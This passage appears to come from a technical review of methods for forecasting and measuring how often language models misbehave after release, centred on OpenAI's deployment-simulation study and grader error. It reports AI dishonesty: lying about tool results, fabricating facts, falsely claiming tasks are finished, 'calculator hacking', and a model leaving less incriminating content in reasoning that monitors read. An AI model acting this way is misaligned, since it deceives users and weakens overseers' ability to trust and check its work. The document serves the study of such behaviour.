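where L is the graded subset, T is the full set, and the superscript w marks averages reweighted to the deployment mix. The term in parentheses is how far the graded subset happens to differ from the full set on the cheap signal. The coefficient $\hat\beta$ converts this into an expected difference in the trusted grade.

For example, the graded subset might have a weighted violation rate of 1.8%, while the AI judge flags 3.0% of that subset and 2.5% of all items. The subset probably contains slightly too many violations by chance. If $\hat\beta$ is 0.6, the estimate is 1.8 − 0.6 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 1.5%. The judge flags too many responses, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the error affects both of the judge's averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

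The benefit depends on how well the signals predict the grades. If the evaluator has graded 10% of the items and the signals account for 80% of the weighted variance in the grades, the estimate's variance is lower by a factor of about 3.6, which is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

The researchers tested a related estimator that measures accuracy at each level of difficulty or question length, without deployment weights. They used eight benchmarks and three models, with 50 to 200 graded items out of 500. The estimator's mean squared error was 5.5 times lower than with trusted grades alone, while the best competing method's was 2.6 times lower. They did not test the deployment-weighted version. Its theory requires known, bounded weights and no conditional shift, so it can estimate the bottom left cell of the table but not the bottom right one.

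Raters can also differ between a test and real use. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) consider a developer whose paid raters are younger than the product's users and sometimes skip sensitive items. Their estimator has the same form as the doubly robust one described earlier, with two additions. The outcome model also receives *persona ratings*, which a language model produces when told to imitate a rater with particular characteristics. The weights also correct for skipped items, so if only two-thirds of raters complete an item, each completed rating gets 1.5 times the weight.

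The estimator was tested on two collections of conversations, PRISM and DICES. The tests varied how much the raters and content differed between the two populations. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the ratings in place of human raters. The DICES test used 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
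|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0% | 7% |
| Doubly robust, with two separate models for the weights | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, with the weights estimated directly | 93% | 86% |

Weighting alone failed almost completely, which suggests that reweighting text with a domain classifier may not be enough. The best version still fell short of 95% on the real ratings. It too assumes no conditional shift, meaning that raters with the same characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations.

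### Why weighting the responses fails

The methods above weight inputs or raters. An evaluator could also try to weight responses, for instance to estimate how a model would behave under a new system prompt using only responses it gave under the old one. Each response's weight would be its probability under the new prompt divided by its probability under the old one.

These weights become extreme because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. If the new prompt makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

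Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried the approach in *Causal Judge Evaluation* with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They recorded responses from Llama 3.3 70B and used them to estimate the quality of four other configurations.

| Configuration to estimate | Effective sample size, raw weights | After stabilizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% |
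| Same model, modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Deliberately unhelpful responses | 0.4% | 84.6% |

The first row should have been 100%, because two copies of the same model assign the same probability to any given response. The researchers suspect that the probabilities they retrieved were unreliable, perhaps because the software divided text into tokens inconsistently. The second row shows the kind of change in conditions that the two-by-two design requires, and there the raw weights kept less than 1% of the sample.

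Stabilizing the weights made them much more equal, but the estimates still did slightly worse than guessing, ranking pairs of configurations correctly 47% of the time rather than 50%. Overlap was still poor. Apart from the copy, only 19–49% of the recorded responses fell in the range that held 90% of the target configuration's responses.

Grading fresh responses from each configuration with a cheap judge, calibrated against a more expensive one, ranked 94% of pairs correctly. An evaluator who can still run the model should therefore generate fresh responses, even if this means grading them less carefully.

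### Counting rare behavior

Many of the behaviors that matter most for safety are much rarer than the violations in the worked example. If a behavior occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 contains two cases on average. About one sample in seven contains no cases, which gives an estimated rate of zero, and about one in seven contains four or more, which gives an estimate at least double the true rate.

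Splitting a gap is harder still because it requires measuring differences between cells. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 under test conditions and 30 under real conditions. The developer would need about 200,000 responses in each cell for a 50% chance of finding a difference significant at the 5% level, and about 400,000 for an 80% chance.

A test that finds no cases at all may also be weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is only half of p. Observing n harmless responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

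$$
\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.
$$

When p is 1%, 458 harmless responses lower the odds by a factor of ten, but when p is 20 per 100,000, the same reduction takes about 23,000. The formula assumes that the responses are roughly independent, so many variants of one prompt provide less evidence.

A developer can estimate the rate more precisely by including more of the requests likely to cause misbehavior and then correcting for this with weights, as Williams and colleagues suggest. For example, a filter that takes little compute might flag 1% of requests and catch 90% of the cases of misbehavior. If the developer grades 5,000 flagged requests and 5,000 others, it would find about 90 cases among the flagged ones. Each of these adds 0.2 per 100,000 to the estimated rate, while each case among the others adds about 20. The standard error is about 7 per 100,000, compared with 14 for a uniform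 sample of 10,000 requests. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from cases the filter misses, so a filter that misses more than expected could cause a large error.

### Errors in grading

When a behavior is rare, the grader's false positives can outnumber the real cases. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses adds about 100 false cases per 100,000 responses. If there are 20 real cases per 100,000 and the grader catches them all, it flags about 120, five-sixths of them false.

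Let r be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

$$
r\,s + (1-r)\,f .
$$

If s and f are the same in both populations, the false cases cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, and the gap keeps its sign. But if f is 0.05% on tidy test prompts and 0.1% on long, messy real conversations, the developer will measure a gap of about +50 per 100,000 even if the model behaves identically. This can happen even if the developer uses the same grader in every cell, because a grader's error rates can vary with the material.

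Changing the grader's instructions can have a much larger effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording a grader's prompt without changing its meaning could move the measured rate of harmful responses by more than 20 points. The evaluator should therefore use exactly the same grader prompt in all four cells.

An evaluator who knew f exactly could subtract the false cases, but an estimate of f may be too imprecise. If people check 10,000 harmless responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the estimate is 100 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 32, which is larger than the true rate of 20. It is much better to have people check the flagged responses. In a sample of 100,000, they would review about 120 and keep the 20 real ones. This removes false positives but doesn't recover cases that the grader missed.

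For more common outcomes, Landesberg and Narayan suggest collecting 50 to 200 trusted grades for each configuration and testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. Three configurations passed in their experiment, but on the deliberately unhelpful responses the judge overrated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator relying on it would have underestimated how much worse those responses were. An evaluator would need to run the same check on each cell of the two-by-two table. For a behavior that occurs 20 times in 100,000, however, 200 trusted grades would probably include no cases.

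The proportion of positive cases in the calibration data can matter too. In a separate test on pairwise preferences, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on data with 30% or 70% positive cases and applied it where about 51% were positive. Its estimates were off by 14 points. A correction based on the judge's error rates, like the formula above solved for r, was off by less than 1 point, but it gave much wider confidence intervals than calibration did when the proportions matched. Test and real inputs often contain very different proportions of violations, so a judge calibrated only on the test could distort the split.

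### Which population to weight toward

Every weight in this section requires a deployment population, and some researchers doubt that open-ended use has one. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that assigning a probability to every possible input provides no evidence that future users will behave that way. What users write depends on their choices, the model's earlier responses, and the interface. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) adds that narrow systems had a stable task, so findings from one setting were informative about another. General-purpose AI has no such task, so each deployment needs its own evidence.

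This objection is weak against a split made after release, because the requests users sent in March are a definite population that the developer can sample. It is much stronger against a prediction for April, or against applying one company's results to another's customers.

Mukundan and colleagues recommend narrower claims when making predictions. An evaluator may be able to describe the population for a bounded workflow, such as summarizing patient records in one hospital. For other uses, the evaluator can report results for a range of plausible populations. In the worked example, if high-risk requests could make up 5% to 20% of deployment, the counterfactual mean lies between 1.2% and 1.8%. The accuracy of this range depends on the list of request types, so Mukundan and colleagues also want developers to state which tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions a claim covers, and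 to monitor for changes.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes recording the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of each study, and checking that they match before combining the results. For example, providers of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The two-by-two table needs the same check, because if one cell came from an older version of the model, a difference between versions would look like an effect of inputs or conditions.

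Even a well-described population changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, medical abstracts and news questions. It predicted each model's accuracy on the next period's items from its accuracy on earlier ones. Using only the most recent year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly data the reduction was about a fifth, and methods that also modeled trends did even better.

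On newer items, two GPT-5.6 models were less accurate at predicting scientific citations but more accurate at answering questions about the news. The models were fixed, so these differences came from the items. Thomas and colleagues did not separate the effects of covariate and conditional shift.

Their results support weighting toward recent traffic instead of using a long-run average. For example, if the share of high-risk requests was 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% over four months and then rises to 12%, the correct rate under test conditions is 1.48%. Using the four-month average gives 1.28%, and using the latest month gives 1.40%. However, the evidence comes from accuracy on fixed kinds of task, and users' requests may change less smoothly.

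## How well has such a split explained errors in predicting behavior after release?

A developer can treat a pre-release test result as a forecast of the rate it will measure in real use, then split the forecast error like any other gap between evaluation and deployment. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI using *deployment simulation*, which means running a new model on conversation openings taken from an earlier model's real use. Theirs appears to be the only published case in which a developer forecast how often a language model would misbehave, measured the rates after release, and split the error into parts.

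### Making and checking the forecasts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the earlier model's conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
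5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task. In deployment, GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses.

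The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous model did. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn a test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. With only three points per line, these forecasts could be far off. For GPT-5.4's help with non-violent wrongdoing, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4.

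### Directions and rates

In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from either model. Without those three cases, simulation got 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7, which reduces simulation's lead from five cases to two. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation got 8 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 9.

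The rate forecasts look good at first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases when there are really 10.

Some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

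The researchers had preregistered the claim that simulation would beat the previous model's rates, meaning that they had publicly recorded it in advance. Their test scored a forecast p for a category by

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr],
$$

where K is the number of flagged responses among N. A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. For an error of a given ratio, the penalty grows with the rate. Forecasting half the true rate costs about ten times as much at 200 per 100,000 as at 20.

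Simulation predicted better than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the claim that simulation predicts better (p = 0.66). A few common behaviors largely determined the average. For lying about tools, simulation predicted 198 per 100,000 and the real rate was 207, while GPT-5.2's rate was 65. For fabricated facts, simulation predicted 127 and the real rate was 322, much closer to GPT-5.2's 268. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better on average.

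Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 others. Large changes matter most to a developer, but the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

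### Amended forecasts and later corrections

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulator more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts baseline, which became stronger when corrected. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were. They report the results at each stage.

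| Stage | Categories won against GPT-5.2's rates | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both corrections hurt the researchers' own method, which is a reason to trust their account. The researchers also say that the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

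### Splitting the forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different inputs, or because the simulator differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers needed one more simulation, which they could run only after release. They ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Let F be the forecast (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's openings), S the rate in this second simulation, and P the rate in production. Then

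$$
\log\frac{F}{P} = \underbrace{\log\frac{F}{S}}_{\text{input part}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{S}{P}}_{\text{environment part}} .
$$

F and S use the same model and simulator, so only the openings differ. S and P use openings from the same deployment, so the difference between them comes from the environment, apart from sampling noise. If X is the opening, the input part corresponds to covariate shift and the environment part to conditional shift, with evaluation as the reference population. The signs are reversed because a negative error means the forecast was too low.

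The signed parts sum to the total error, so they can cancel. They seem to do so in the published rates for non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 21.3 per 100,000, the simulation on GPT-5.1's own openings gave 30.4, and the real rate was 23.6. In natural logarithms, the input part is −0.36 and the environment part is +0.25, for a total of −0.10. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of only 1.1, although the two parts were off by factors of 1.4 and 1.3. Williams and colleagues mostly report errors as ratios that are always at least 1, which omit the sign, so readers can't see this cancellation from them.

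For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment part. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. With a perfect simulator, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment part for calculator hacking must therefore be a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8, which is about 70% of the error on a logarithmic scale.

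The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software used to sample responses and the production software, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because the sampling software, unlike what users will ask, is under the developer's control.

### An earlier release points the other way

The published rates also allow the same split for GPT-5.2, if the study used GPT-5.2's own openings to simulate the GPT-5.2 rates it compares with GPT-5.4's. The layout of the results implies that it did, and OpenAI later described such a comparison for GPT-5.6. The table shows five of the nine categories, with rates per 100,000 and errors in natural logarithms.

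| Category | Forecast, on GPT-5.1's openings | Simulated, on GPT-5.2's openings | Production | Input part | Environment part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | −1.44 | +0.05 | −1.39 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | −1.56 | +0.22 | −1.35 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | −0.98 | +0.12 | −0.85 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.65 |
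| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | +0.66 | −0.22 | +0.44 |

Here the input part causes the largest errors, and it is the larger part in seven of the nine categories. The self-harm forecast is probably based on only two or three cases, but the violent wrongdoing forecast is based on about a dozen, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Disallowed sexual content was the only large change that the simulation predicted in the wrong direction. GPT-5.2 produced about a third less of it than GPT-5.1 when given the openings of GPT-5.1's conversations, so the simulation predicted a fall. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. According to the split, the simulation was nearly accurate for GPT-5.2's responses to its own users' conversations, but those conversations led to violations much more often than GPT-5.1's.

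The two releases may differ because they involve different kinds of behavior. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, which a simulator can easily get wrong, while a sexual or violent request usually contains most of what the model needs to respond. The GPT-5.2 figures cover only disallowed content, so they can't be used to test this explanation. They do show that the environment is not always the main source of error, as it was in GPT-5.4's largest errors.

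### What the two parts contain

The input part reflects the model's own behavior as well as what users want. An opening can include several earlier responses, which in GPT-5.2's conversations were written by GPT-5.2. If a model is more willing to begin a sexual story, more of its conversations will contain one, and the next user message will more often ask it to continue. This increase falls in the input part of the split, although the model helped cause it. Simulating a single response from an older model's openings can't capture this effect before release.

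The openings were also 6 to 15 weeks out of date, since they came from GPT-5.2 conversations dated 11 December to 31 January, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. Given how much rates drifted within each deployment, the researchers now think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations. Some of that drift may have come from the system prompt instead of from users. If OpenAI changed the prompt during the two weeks in March and the simulator kept one version, the difference would count toward the environment part.

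OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports "significant biases" in the simulated rates. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details for privacy also contributes, by causing false positives for fabricated facts. For example, a grader might flag a placeholder as a fabricated fact.

The study also gives the split in only one order. The reverse order requires running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's openings in the real product, which is the fourth cell of the two-by-two design. The data filters, such as excluding business accounts, apply to both the forecasts and the real rates, so they don't create an error.

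### Rare and new failures

A forecast error can be split into parts only if it can be measured. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

New kinds of misbehavior pose a separate problem because no grader for them exists yet. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, and their search of its real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that was the model's most common misaligned behavior.

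### Simulating tools

The environment part is hardest to control when a model works with files and online services. Williams and colleagues had a judge compare simulated and real coding sessions. They also measured the environment part more directly by using their tool simulator to rerun GPT-5.4 on its own internal coding sessions and comparing the rates of misaligned behavior with the real ones. OpenAI describes these rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other.

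Errors are one thing a simulator can miss. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that failing tools and unexpectedly edited files prompt models to mention that they might be in a test. If so, a simulation in which every tool works would produce too few such remarks. Giving the simulator the original session helps because the simulator can then reproduce the original failures, but this helps less when the new model acts differently from the original one.

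*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests AI customer-service agents in simulated conversations, which caught failed tool calls before customers saw them. In the simulations, tools that make changes return made-up responses in the right format, so the real systems behind those tools go untested. Nubank therefore uses simulation to screen out bad versions and relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

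### Public conversations as a substitute

Williams and colleagues tested how well outside evaluators could forecast without private conversations by running GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older models. Forecasts from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

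Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11, so a prediction for a behavior that occurs 20 times per 100,000 could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. This accuracy may be enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate.

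Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six categories connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their 3.6-fold average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless they averaged the errors in different ways or a few extreme values dominate. Larger errors on agentic categories are expected anyway, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

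Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat is open to anyone, so it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehavior, and the two sets of scores ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may reflect general quality instead of serious risks, and that the judge might favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same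 ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the concern about favoritism remains.

### Use since the study

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the error split, but OpenAI has changed its own forecasts because of it. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compare simulations of GPT-5.5 and the new model, both responding to GPT-5.5's openings in the same simulator. If the simulator multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out in the comparison.

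For harassment in GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 36.5 per 100,000, but the real rate was 63.4. The simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was also too low, at 37.6 compared with a real rate of 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate. Across the nine categories with published figures, this adjustment lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.25, although it makes about as many forecasts worse as it improves. The adjustment can't correct for a change in inputs, which was the larger problem for GPT-5.2.

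The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, but 40% more sexual content and 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. Only these two changes were significant, at the 10% level and without a correction for testing many categories. At that level, a developer who tested ten categories in which nothing had changed would expect about one significant result by chance.

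OpenAI also reran GPT-5.5 on its own openings and found a median environment error of only 1.2 times. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where noise could explain them. The simulator thus seems to have improved. But OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, so the input part of those forecasts' error remains unknown.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. The matching rules out different inputs as the cause, but the two models may not be equally easy to grade. The grader reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. To explain the whole drop, the grader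 would have to catch Astra's misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's, though a smaller difference could explain part of it. OpenAI also warns that results from its own employees' coding tasks do not directly measure safety in outside use.
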